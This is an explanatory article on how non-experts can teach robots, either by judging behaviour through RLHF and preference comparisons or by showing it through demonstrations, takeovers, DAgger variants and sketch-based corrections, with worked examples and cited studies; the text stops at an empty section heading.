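# Teaching robots by judging or by showing: reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct policy teaching for non-experts

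## How a person can teach a robot, and who counts as a non-expert

Robot teaching means getting a robot to do a task by giving it examples, corrections or judgments instead of writing a program for it. It is needed when a task differs from home to home. A robot vacuum cleaner needs only one button because floors are much alike. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, contrast it with a robot that would clean up a kitchen, which would have to learn each house's layout, where the bowls go, and rules such as keeping one particular knife out of the dishwasher because it rusts. No manufacturer can program all of that in advance, and few of the residents who know it can program. Robots of this kind are only now reaching homes. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes start-ups that are beginning to test humanoids there, and experts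 who expect wider adoption to take years.

A person can teach a robot in two broad ways. In direct teaching, the person supplies actions, or changes to actions, and the robot learns to act accordingly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the person only judges what the robot does. Software fits a model to those judgments, and the robot practises until its behaviour scores well on the model.

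### A full mug and a laptop

A household robot arm might have to carry a full mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop, while someone sits nearby. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a version of this task with a seven-jointed arm, where four things matter: the mug's distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its distance from the person, and how upright it is. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) also uses a mug, and points out that people can object to the robot's behaviour for two reasons. The robot may be doing the job wrong (the mug tilts and coffee spills), or it may be doing it in a way this particular person dislikes (the mug travels too high).

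A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into its next action. The policy is now usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs a small movement of each joint, repeating this cycle until the robot has put the mug down. A trajectory is the record of each situation and action in one whole carry. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the mug passes the laptop.

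A reward is a number for how good an action is in a given situation. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, s₀ and a₀ are the first situation and action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the mug, both Merker and Losey's groups use something simpler, a weighted sum of the features that matter:

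reward = w₁ × distance from laptop + w₂ × height + w₃ × distance from person + w₄ × uprightness

The weights represent what a person wants. Suppose the arm can take two paths. The direct path passes over the keyboard with the mug upright, while the detour keeps well clear of the laptop but tips the mug a little on the turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, the direct path gets 0.1 for laptop distance and 1.0 for uprightness, and the detour gets 0.8 and 0.7. Someone who gives both features a weight of 1 scores the direct path at 1.1 and the detour at 1.5. Someone with an old laptop and a new carpet might give laptop distance a weight of only 0.2, which changes the scores to 1.02 and 0.86 and puts the direct path ahead. The robot cannot see these weights, so it has to infer them from something the person does or do without them.

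Imitation learning does not use rewards. The teacher uses the robot's arm to carry a mug several times while software records each situation and the action the teacher chose. Training then adjusts the policy until its output matches those actions. The drawback is that the policy has examples only for the situations the teacher encountered.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, each action earns a reward, and training changes the policy to raise its expected return. This requires no example of a good carry, but it does require a reward and many attempts, a fair share of them bad. RLHF is reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can write the reward down. It uses a reward model instead, which is a learned function that predicts how the teacher would score a piece of behaviour.

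### What the person does and what the robot receives

Researchers classify human input in various ways. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, names four main types (demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking) and treats language separately. The finer division below separates inputs that require different things from the teacher.

| Input | What the person does | What the robot receives |
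|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Carries the mug from start to finish, by moving the arm by hand or by remote control | A whole trajectory, with the person's action at every moment |
| Takeover | Watches the robot, seizes control as the mug drifts over the keyboard, steers clear, hands control back | A short run of the person's actions, starting from trouble the robot got into by itself, plus the moment at which the person stepped in |
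| Correction | Pushes the moving arm away from the laptop, or amends its path afterwards | A change relative to what the robot was doing |
| Live score | Presses a "good" or "bad" button while the robot moves | A number attached to the last few moments of behaviour |
| Comparison | Watches two carries and picks the better one | Which of the two the person preferred |
| Rating | Watches one carry and gives it, say, 3 out of 5 | One number for the whole carry |
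| Spoken remark | Says "keep it further from the laptop" | A sentence, which software must turn into an action, a score or a rule |

The first three are direct teaching and the next three are judgments. A spoken remark can be direct teaching, such as the correction "further left", or a judgment, such as the comparison "that was better".

Researchers also distinguish takeovers from corrections in different ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines an intervention as happening while the robot acts and a correction as coming afterwards, so a push in mid-carry counts as an intervention. This timing matters because software can compare a corrected path with the finished original, but after an intervention it can only estimate what the robot would have done next.

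A robot can also learn different things from the same input, depending on how its software interprets it. When a person pushes the robot's arm to move the mug away from the laptop, the software can treat the new path as a partial demonstration and copy it. It can also treat the push as a comparison, since the person evidently preferred the new path to the old one. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) finds both interpretations in earlier research. Losey and colleagues use the push to re-estimate the weights in the reward, so the correction can affect what the robot does elsewhere. After someone has pushed the arm closer to one table, the robot will also move closer to a second table, even though nobody has corrected it there. The disagreement between judging and showing is therefore about both what input people can give and which algorithm then uses it, and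 it helps to consider these separately.

### Three kinds of expertise

Chernova and Thomaz describe non-expert teachers as "domain experts but not robotics experts". *LEADOR* (2021) presents a method for experts in a field of application to help design social robots and specify their behaviour. It is intended for similar teachers, such as therapists, shop owners and school teachers, rather than engineers. Baraka and colleagues assume a teacher who knows something about the task but may lack expertise not only in robotics but also in machine learning and teaching. Since "non-expert" can refer to a lack of different kinds of expertise, it is useful to distinguish between knowing the task, handling the robot and understanding the learning algorithm.

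Knowing a task can mean being able to do it or only being able to recognise when it is done well. This distinction hardly matters for carrying a mug of coffee, but it does for many other tasks, and it is the main reason to think judging suits more people. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, a teacher who evaluates needs to be able to assess performance but needs no expertise in the task. This slightly understates what the teacher must know, since someone who doesn't know that a hot mug should stay away from a child's elbow will approve an unsafe way of carrying it. Recognition can also fail. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, that has to learn a comfortable gait. If the wearer is asked to compare two bad gaits, they will struggle to say which is better.

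Handling the robot is a separate skill from knowing the task. A person can have carried coffee for forty years without ever having moved a mug with a robot's seven joints and gripper. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) notes that guiding an arm by hand means controlling several directions of movement at once, which limits the problems on which a teacher can give good demonstrations. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared guiding by hand with two kinds of remote control, and people found hand guidance the most intuitive but physically tiring. Even a simple push can teach the wrong thing, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. A push that moves the mug away from the laptop may also tilt it, and a robot that treats every part of the push as intended will learn that tilting is fine.

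The third kind, understanding the algorithm, is the easiest to overlook. A teacher who doesn't know that a policy learns only from the situations in its data may repeat the same perfect carry ten times instead of demonstrating it from several starting points. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) trained novices in how to teach a robot simple movements. Teaching ability, measured by how accurately the robot then performed, rose by 79% on average, and by 64% for movements that the training had not included. Those gains are hard to explain by better knowledge of the movements themselves.

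The inputs in the table draw on these three kinds of expertise very unevenly:

- A demonstration calls for all three: doing the task, doing it through the robot, and choosing which situations to cover.
- A takeover needs the same control of the robot, plus quick reactions, but the robot's own mistakes now determine which situations come up.
- A correction requires knowing which way the robot should change. The person need not be able to carry out the whole movement, though a physical push still takes some handling.
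- A live score needs almost no handling. It leans on the algorithm instead, because some programs read a "good" as praise for the action itself and others as a sign that the action beat the robot's usual standard. A teacher who stops pressing the button once the robot is merely competent will confuse the first sort of program.
- A comparison asks only for recognition of the better carry.
- A rating adds the burden of a steady scale, so that a 3 in the first minute still means a 3 in the fortieth.
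- A spoken remark needs no handling, but it does require some sense of which phrases the software can interpret.

Paid robot operators are a different population from householders. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. He may have no special knowledge of coffee, but he gets more practice at handling the robot in a week than a householder is likely to get in a year. Results from operators like him are therefore little evidence of what a householder could manage.

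### Three costs that go by one name

Papers on robot learning often call a method "sample-efficient", meaning that it learns from little data. But "little" can mean few human inputs, few minutes of human time, or few hours of robot time, and a method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Some made-up but plausible figures for the mug show how. Ten one-minute demonstrations are ten inputs and take ten minutes of both the person's and the robot's time. With takeovers, the robot might run for an hour while the person steps in twenty times, for fifteen seconds each. That is twenty inputs and only five minutes of steering, but the person has to watch for the whole hour because they cannot know in advance when the mug will drift. Two hundred comparisons, each between two five-second clips with two seconds to answer, take the person forty minutes. The person can take breaks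 and needn't be near the robot, but the robot may have to practise for many hours between batches of questions. In this example, demonstrations need the fewest inputs and the least time from both the person and the robot, but only if the person can produce ten good ones. Comparisons need the most inputs but take less of the person's time than takeovers.

A robot can train for much longer than a person can supervise it. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), which combines takeovers with live scores, starts from ten demonstrations and aims to learn from very little data, on the grounds that nobody can supervise a robot for hours or days. Teaching also takes mental effort, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) count separately from time in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Ten minutes of steering a full mug over a keyboard may well be more tiring than forty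 minutes of picking clips.

Many RLHF experiments don't measure how long a person spends teaching, because they use a simulated teacher. This is a program that answers questions in a person's place, usually by looking up the task's true reward. It answers instantly and without fatigue, so the number of questions is the only measure of human effort in these experiments.

### Where the two sides part

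RLHF is attractive because judging a robot's attempt at a task is easier than doing the task, but direct teaching gives the robot more to learn from. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, watching demands the least of people because they need not be able to demonstrate the task, but it often cannot match the density of information in what people do. In Merker and colleagues' simulation, for example, a single demonstration contains 147 joint angles (seven joints at 21 points along the path), while a choice between two clips provides one bit.

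In RLHF, the robot uses trial and error to learn what the person's feedback doesn't reveal about the right action. The survey of interactive imitation learning places human inputs on a spectrum by how much they reveal about that action. As inputs reveal more, the robot needs to explore less by itself, and the outcome depends more on the person supervising.

Raw counts of information overstate the value of demonstrations, however. Merker and colleagues start from the observation that people can attend to only so much at once. A teacher concentrating on the laptop may steer the mug carelessly close to the person in the next chair, and the recording doesn't directly show which of the 147 numbers the teacher meant. A comparison carries far less information, but software can choose two clips that differ on exactly the point in doubt. How much more a robot learns from a demonstration than from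 a comparison therefore depends on the teacher.

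## The case for showing: demonstrations and takeovers

In direct teaching, the teacher supplies the right action for each situation, so nobody has to define a reward and the robot doesn't have to search for good behaviour by trial and error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example of a task that is simple to show but hard to capture in a reward. It adds that skipping exploration tends to reduce the data a robot needs and often makes training much more stable. Someone who shows the robot how to carry the mug around the laptop doesn't have to specify how to weigh the mug's tilt against its distance from the laptop, and the robot doesn't have to spill coffee on the keyboard to learn to avoid it.

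This argument counts only partly against RLHF, which also spares people from writing a reward. But RLHF still requires the robot to practice, and its reward model can be wrong in ways the teacher doesn't notice. Showing is therefore most attractive where practice is slow, expensive or dangerous. However, it makes the robot depend heavily on its teacher, because a policy that copies a clumsy person will also be clumsy.

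### Copying as prediction

The simplest form of direct teaching is behaviour cloning, which turns the problem into ordinary supervised learning. A program that learns to name the animal in a photograph trains on photographs with the right names attached. In behaviour cloning, the situation s takes the place of the photograph, and the teacher's action a takes the place of the name. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make a loss as small as possible:

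L(θ) = average of ‖π_θ(s) − a‖² over all recorded pairs (s, a)

Here π_θ(s) is the action the policy proposes in situation s. If the teacher moved the mug 5 cm to the left and the policy proposes 3 cm, that pair adds 4 to the sum, while a proposal of 4 cm would add 1.

Some policies output a probability for each action instead of a single action. These are usually trained with the logarithmic loss, −log π_θ(a | s). The loss is 0.22 if the policy gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if it gave that action a probability of 0.1.

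Minimizing squared error can work badly when teachers demonstrate a task differently, because it averages their actions. If half the demonstrations pass to the left of the laptop and half to the right, the action with the lowest average error goes straight over it. This is one reason many robots now use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and remove noise in steps until a plausible sequence of actions remains. Many of these policies also produce actions in chunks. Li and colleagues, for instance, trained a policy that predicts sixteen actions at a time and carries out the first eight before taking a new observation.

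### How small errors grow

A cloned policy has examples only of situations the teacher encountered, so one small mistake can lead to larger ones, a problem researchers call compounding error. If the mug drifts a centimetre towards the laptop, where the teacher never took it, the robot's next action is more likely to be wrong and may move the mug even further from anything in the recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If the policy π picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the teacher π* visits, then

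J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If a robot has an error rate of ε per step over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. One mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps (twenty seconds of carrying at five actions per second), this bound is 100, which is every step in the run, so it permits total failure.

The actual worst case at these numbers is milder than the bound. A robot that errs 1% of the time and never recovers from its first error will spend about 37 of the 100 steps in trouble on average. That is still a poor result for a policy that looks 99% correct on the recordings. With an error rate of 0.1%, the average would fall to about 5 steps.

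The picture changes if the policy has an error rate of ε in the situations that the robot itself reaches. Ross and colleagues then obtain

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes control immediately afterwards. When the teacher can put things right at once, u is about 1, and the extra cost falls from 100 to 1.

The advantage depends on u, though. A robot can correct a mug's drift, but when it makes a mistake it can't undo, such as emptying the mug over a keyboard, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The two error rates are also not equally easy to achieve, because being right 99% of the time in every situation a robot can get into is harder than being right 99% of the time along a teacher's path.

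### DAgger: labelling the robot's own mistakes

To get a low error rate where the robot actually goes, the teacher has to supply actions there. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and software trains a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The robot runs that policy and records the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
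3. The teacher labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Software adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The cycle returns to the second step. After the last round, the researchers keep whichever policy does best in a validation test.

In a variant, the teacher's action controls the robot at each step with probability β, which shrinks each round. This keeps the poor early policies from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

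Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round used one lap of data. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

Their second test, on a Super Mario game, shows the cause more clearly. The teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there because it had no examples of getting free. A skilled teacher can thus be a poor source of data about recovery because they seldom need to recover.

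### HG-DAgger: taking over only when needed

The labelling step suits a program better than a person. The teacher has to state what they would do while the robot does something else, which is like turning a disconnected steering wheel. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this deprives people of the feedback they rely on. An earlier study by Laskey and colleagues, in which people labelled robot states, raised the same concern. In the variant with β, control switches between person and policy from one step to the next, which feels like lag in the controls and leads people to overcorrect.

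Kelly and colleagues let the person decide instead, which is why the method is called "human-gated", the "HG" in its name. The person takes over when they judge that the robot has entered an unsafe situation, and has uninterrupted control until they hand it back. Software records the person's actions only during these takeovers and adds them to the original demonstrations before training the next policy.

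Kelly and colleagues compared the three methods on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All three started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, and received about 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the policy gained more control, and Kelly and colleagues suspected that the apparent lag was making the driver's labels worse. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that five obstacle layouts are too few for a firm conclusion.

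The moments when people take over are also informative. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks and measured how much their outputs disagreed, which they called doubt. They used the average doubt at the last quarter of takeovers as a danger threshold. In simulation, the policy collided about one-twelfth as often when it started from points below the threshold as when it started from points above it.

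Kelly and colleagues ruled out HG-DAgger for tasks where people cannot spot danger and take over in time. A person probably has enough warning when a mug tilts, but may not when a glass slips out of the gripper.

### Is the extra teaching necessary?

For more than a decade, the gap between T²ε and uTε was the standard theoretical reason for having the teacher respond to the robot's own behaviour. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of this gap came from the way researchers had analysed cloning. For a policy trained with the logarithmic loss on n demonstrations, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

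shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward the task can give, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. The length of the task, T, does not appear.

The proof is based on whole trajectories instead of single steps. The policy and the teacher face the same situations until the first step where they would choose different actions. The chance that they disagree at some point in a trajectory is therefore the same whether the teacher or the robot is acting, so a policy that rarely disagrees with the teacher on the teacher's trajectories will also rarely disagree when the robot is acting.

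The result holds under conditions, and they matter for a robot:

- The teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. For teachers who vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee.
- Some policy among the candidates reproduces the teacher exactly.
- The policy uses the same network at every step, as nearly all modern ones do, so that a longer task doesn't require a larger set of candidates.
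- The total reward does not grow with the length of the task, as when a delivered mug earns one point. If every step earns a reward, the shortfall can grow in proportion to T, though no longer with T².

Under these conditions, no interactive method can do better in every case. But the formula is a poor guide to how many demonstrations to collect. In a made-up example with a million candidate policies, one point for delivery and 95% confidence, it guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 points only after about 1,400 demonstrations.

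The condition that some candidate policy matches the teacher exactly is the hardest to meet in a kitchen. Kelly and colleagues' method assumes that the person can see things that are missing from the policy's input. If the mug hides the laptop from the robot's camera but not from the householder, no policy that relies on this camera can reproduce what the householder does. Foster and colleagues also construct a case in which the teacher's first move is very hard to copy but easy to make up for afterwards, and DAgger needs far less data than cloning. They call the case somewhat contrived, but a domestic version is not hard to imagine. A robot may never learn a person's many ways of grasping a mug, but it may not need to if it can straighten the mug afterwards.

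Robot actions, unlike those in the theory, are also continuous, so a policy will practically never output exactly the same joint movement as its teacher, even though it could choose exactly the same chess move. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this can make compounding error far worse than T². The paper constructs systems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the teacher is smooth and predictable, yet any similarly smooth and predictable copy accumulates errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues had found no significant growth in error with length when they cloned a simulated walking figure, which also has continuous actions.

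Some solutions require nothing more of the teacher while the robot runs. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that acting in sufficiently long chunks prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms roughly meet this condition, because the policy only sets where the gripper should go and a fast low-level controller steadies the arm on the way. For systems without this stability, they add small random disturbances while the teacher demonstrates, so that the recordings include corrections. On one simulated running task, this did about as well as methods that consult the teacher repeatedly. It may be less convenient when a person is controlling the arm, given what Kelly and colleagues found about lag, because the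 arm would keep twitching in ways the teacher did not intend.

Theory therefore no longer supports a general claim that cloning fails on long tasks without takeovers. The main arguments for takeovers are now more practical. Robots see less than their teachers, and ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries.

### Ways of giving a demonstration

All of this assumes a teacher who can produce good actions in the first place. How hard that is depends on the interface.

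In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher guides the robot's arm by hand and can put the gripper where it should go without translating the movement into commands. The teacher must be able to reach the robot and move it safely, and must pay attention to the whole arm, including the elbow. Remote control removes the physical effort, but the teacher has to translate movements into commands. For example, tilting a mug while moving it sideways takes two separate commands with a joystick.

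Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, measured these differences with eight people, five of whom had never guided a robot arm by hand. Each person demonstrated three tasks with each of three interfaces, and the robot then replayed the recordings. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

| Interface | Putting a peg in a bowl | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
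|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | 88.0%, 17 s | 83.0%, 20 s | 58.1%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99.2%, 26 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 53.1%, 65 s |
| Hand gestures tracked by a sensor | 92.7%, 38 s | 72.2%, 42 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

The choice of interface affected time much more than success. Wrapping the cable took almost three times as long with a joystick as with hand guidance, but the success rates were only five percentage points apart, and success depended more on the task than on the interface. All eight people found hand guidance the easiest. The success rates measure only whether the robot could repeat a recorded movement under the same conditions, whereas a policy also has to work when the mug starts somewhere new.

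Li and colleagues then trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task from each interface. Hand-guided demonstrations produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. They worked less well for pressing a sanitiser pump, because the recordings captured where the arm went but not how hard the person pushed. Mixing a few hand-guided demonstrations with remote-controlled ones worked better than using either alone. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave a 75% success rate, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones.

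One person, who had practised with every interface, supplied all the data for those policies. Li and colleagues also collected demonstrations from twelve students, six of whom had little or no experience training robots. They left those six out of the analysis of data quality because these students' recordings were too noisy and varied too much from person to person. The policy results are therefore weak evidence about what a novice's demonstrations would produce.

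With a handheld gripper, people can demonstrate a task without the robot. The teacher does the task with a device shaped like the robot's gripper, which takes little more skill than using kitchen tongs. But people forget what the robot can't do, so they may still need feedback about its limits. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, point out that natural movements may be too quick for a robot to follow, and that the recordings contain no robot commands, so software has to infer them. Their device vibrates when a movement exceeds the robot's limits, and afterwards the teacher can see the recorded path coloured by how feasible each part was. In experiments with 15 participants and two tasks, this system improved imitation performance more than 3.2-fold over learning without the feedback.

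Filming people's bare hands requires even less of the teacher. Takahashi and colleagues mention a system by Qin and colleagues that films hand movements and converts them into movements of a simulated robot hand. This shifts work from the teacher to the software, which must account for the differences between a human hand and a robot's and supply commands that the video doesn't contain.

### Takeovers with large pretrained policies

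In 2026, a common starting point is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers adapt it to a task with demonstrations, and takeovers then address the remaining failures. *SOP* (2026) describes a system that improves VLAs on real robots while the robots fold cloth, assemble boxes and restock shelves. Its two training methods are HG-DAgger, which is eight years old, and RECAP, which combines takeovers with reinforcement learning.

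Takeovers still require both a robot and a person to watch it. *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the person but removes the need for the robot. The teacher performs the task with a handheld gripper while the current policy uses the same camera views to predict what it would do. Software samples ten predictions and measures how far they are from the teacher's movement, allowing for how much they differ from one another. When the gap is large, the teacher records a new demonstration from that point to the end of the subtask. On a table-clearing task, this method gave better results than HG-DAgger and collected data 5.63 times as fast. However, the policy is tested only in situations the teacher reaches, so a mistake that only the robot would make can go unnoticed.

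*Agentic-Teacher* (2026) replaces the person with a software agent that generates the corrections. The agent may well be able to rescue a failed grasp, but it cannot account for a householder's preference, such as keeping the mug low, unless someone specifies it.

For non-experts, the more promising change is to make takeovers easier. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets the user correct a robot without steering it. The user draws a line on the robot's camera image for the gripper to follow, marks a point for it to reach, or gives a rough direction. These inputs don't specify how the gripper should turn or how fast it should move, so software fills in the rest in two stages.

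In the first stage, a small VLA turns the sketch into a draft, which is a complete chunk of actions. Zou and colleagues trained this VLA on 500 recordings of the robot moving about in unstructured play. Nobody had to draw anything for the training, because software drew the line or point a user would have drawn to request each recorded movement, with random shifts to imitate people's imprecision.

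The second stage blends the draft with the habits of the robot's main policy, which has to be one that works by removing noise. In the basic version, the software adds noise to the draft and lets the main policy clean it up:

noisy action = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × random noise

If γ is 0, the robot follows the draft exactly, and if γ is 1, it ignores the user. The software starts with a low γ and raises it with each new chunk, so the robot mostly follows the draft at first and the policy gradually resumes control. Zou and colleagues found that even a little cleaning could change the draft abruptly. To make the handover smoother, their final version runs the policy's noise-removal process backwards from the draft, then mixes in random noise.

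They tested steering on a robot that had learned to put bread into a pot or either slot of a toaster. The written instruction was the same for all three targets, so it did not specify which one the user wanted. With the VLA π0.5 as the main policy, task progress averaged 59.6% without steering and between 72% and 90% with it, depending on the target. Across the three kinds of policy they tried, the robot moved as the user had indicated in more than 95% of interventions.

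The steered runs served as new training data, as in DAgger. After two or three rounds, π0.5's success rate rose by an average of 15.5% across three tasks (inserting bread, hanging a cup and pushing a ball), while the average number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60. On the bread task, averaged over the three kinds of policy, success rose by 21.3% and interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

Some successful runs made poor training data because they contained wobbles, repeated grasps or long detours, and policies trained on an unfiltered selection moved more jerkily. Zou and colleagues therefore kept only runs that resembled the original demonstrations and did not take much longer. This filtering matters for novices, who are likely to produce more flawed runs, though it might also discard a good but unusual solution.

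Six people who had never used the system also tried it on the bread task after a five-minute introduction. They got about as far as experienced users did and much further than the robot did alone. They had to intervene more often than experienced users, who could see a failure coming and prevent it. The trial tested whether novices could steer the robot through the task, not whether training on their sketches would improve a policy.

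RoboPrompt also starts from a policy that can already do much of the job. For each task, Zou and colleagues first collected 100 demonstrations by remote control with a specialised hand controller, and their filter relies on expert demonstrations as well. After five minutes' instruction, a householder could use the system to correct a robot, but someone far more skilled would first have had to teach the robot the task.

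## The case for judging: comparisons and learned rewards

Direct teaching needs someone who can produce good actions, which is close to impossible for some robots. Hopper is a simulated robot made of a single jointed leg, with no counterpart in the human body. Few people could steer it through a backflip, but almost anyone can see whether it has landed one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught it to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, using 900 human judgments of which of two short clips was better.

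RLHF can also train a robot to outperform its teacher. A cloned policy is trained only to match its teacher, but a reward model can score carries that nobody has demonstrated, so training can search for one that is faster than the teacher's and just as safe. This works only if the model's scores stay accurate for behaviour the person has never judged.

Earlier researchers had tried using a person's feedback directly as the reward. That is impractical when training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, because the person would have to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the robot's behaviour and trained a reward model to score the rest.

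### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in a simulator. The reward model scores each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that they can't tell, in which case the software discards the pair.
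3. Software trains the reward model on the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps practising while the person thinks or takes a break, and it always uses the latest version of the reward model. Early clips show little more than flailing. On the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from an untrained policy, and requests for comparisons became less frequent as training went on.

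When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range, because longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame.

### From a choice to a reward

The reward model is a neural network that gives each step a number. To learn from choices, it needs a rule that connects these numbers to what a person will pick. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, then

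P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the model gives a total of 2 to a clip where the mug stays clear of the laptop, and 1 to a clip where it passes over the keyboard. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the predicted chance of the person picking the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is

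loss = −log P(the clip the person chose)

If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If they pick the second, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the network to make the person's choice more likely, and the adjustment is nearly three times as strong after the surprising answer as after the expected one. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which here gives a loss of 0.81. Training can reduce that to 0.69 by making the two totals equal.

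People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, and the formula above handles this badly. If the totals differ by 10, it gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip produces a loss of 10 and can distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random:

P(adjusted) = 0.9 × P + 0.05

This barely changes the probability in the mug example, which goes from 73% to 71%. But no answer can now have a probability below 5%, so the loss never exceeds 3.

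The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether both carries were good or both were terrible. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

### What 700 comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, ranging from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot called Ant run. Each task had a true reward, which they hid from the learning algorithm and used to measure the results. With 700 comparisons, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. On most tasks, a person's answers ranged from half as useful as a simulated teacher's to equally useful. Ant was an exception, where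 the person's answers were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

Contractors who knew neither the robots nor the algorithm gave most of the answers. They averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. This is good evidence that people without training can do the judging, although these contractors had written criteria to follow. For Hopper, they had to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right and use its height as a tie-breaker. Applying someone else's rule is easier than deciding what you want from a robot and sticking to it for 700 answers. Each result with human answers also comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the eight tasks.

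The backflip is weaker evidence about non-experts. The researchers gave those 900 answers themselves, in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also used the method on Atari video games. They told contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging clips of it, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were confusing.

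They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a simulated teacher. In one of these tests, all the comparisons came from the start of training, so the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed. The results were poor: in the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The reward model had learned from clips of early play, and it missed part of what mattered once the policy improved.

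As with DAgger, the teacher therefore has to come back as the robot improves. Each session is easier, because the teacher only chooses between clips instead of supplying the right action.

### Choosing which question to ask

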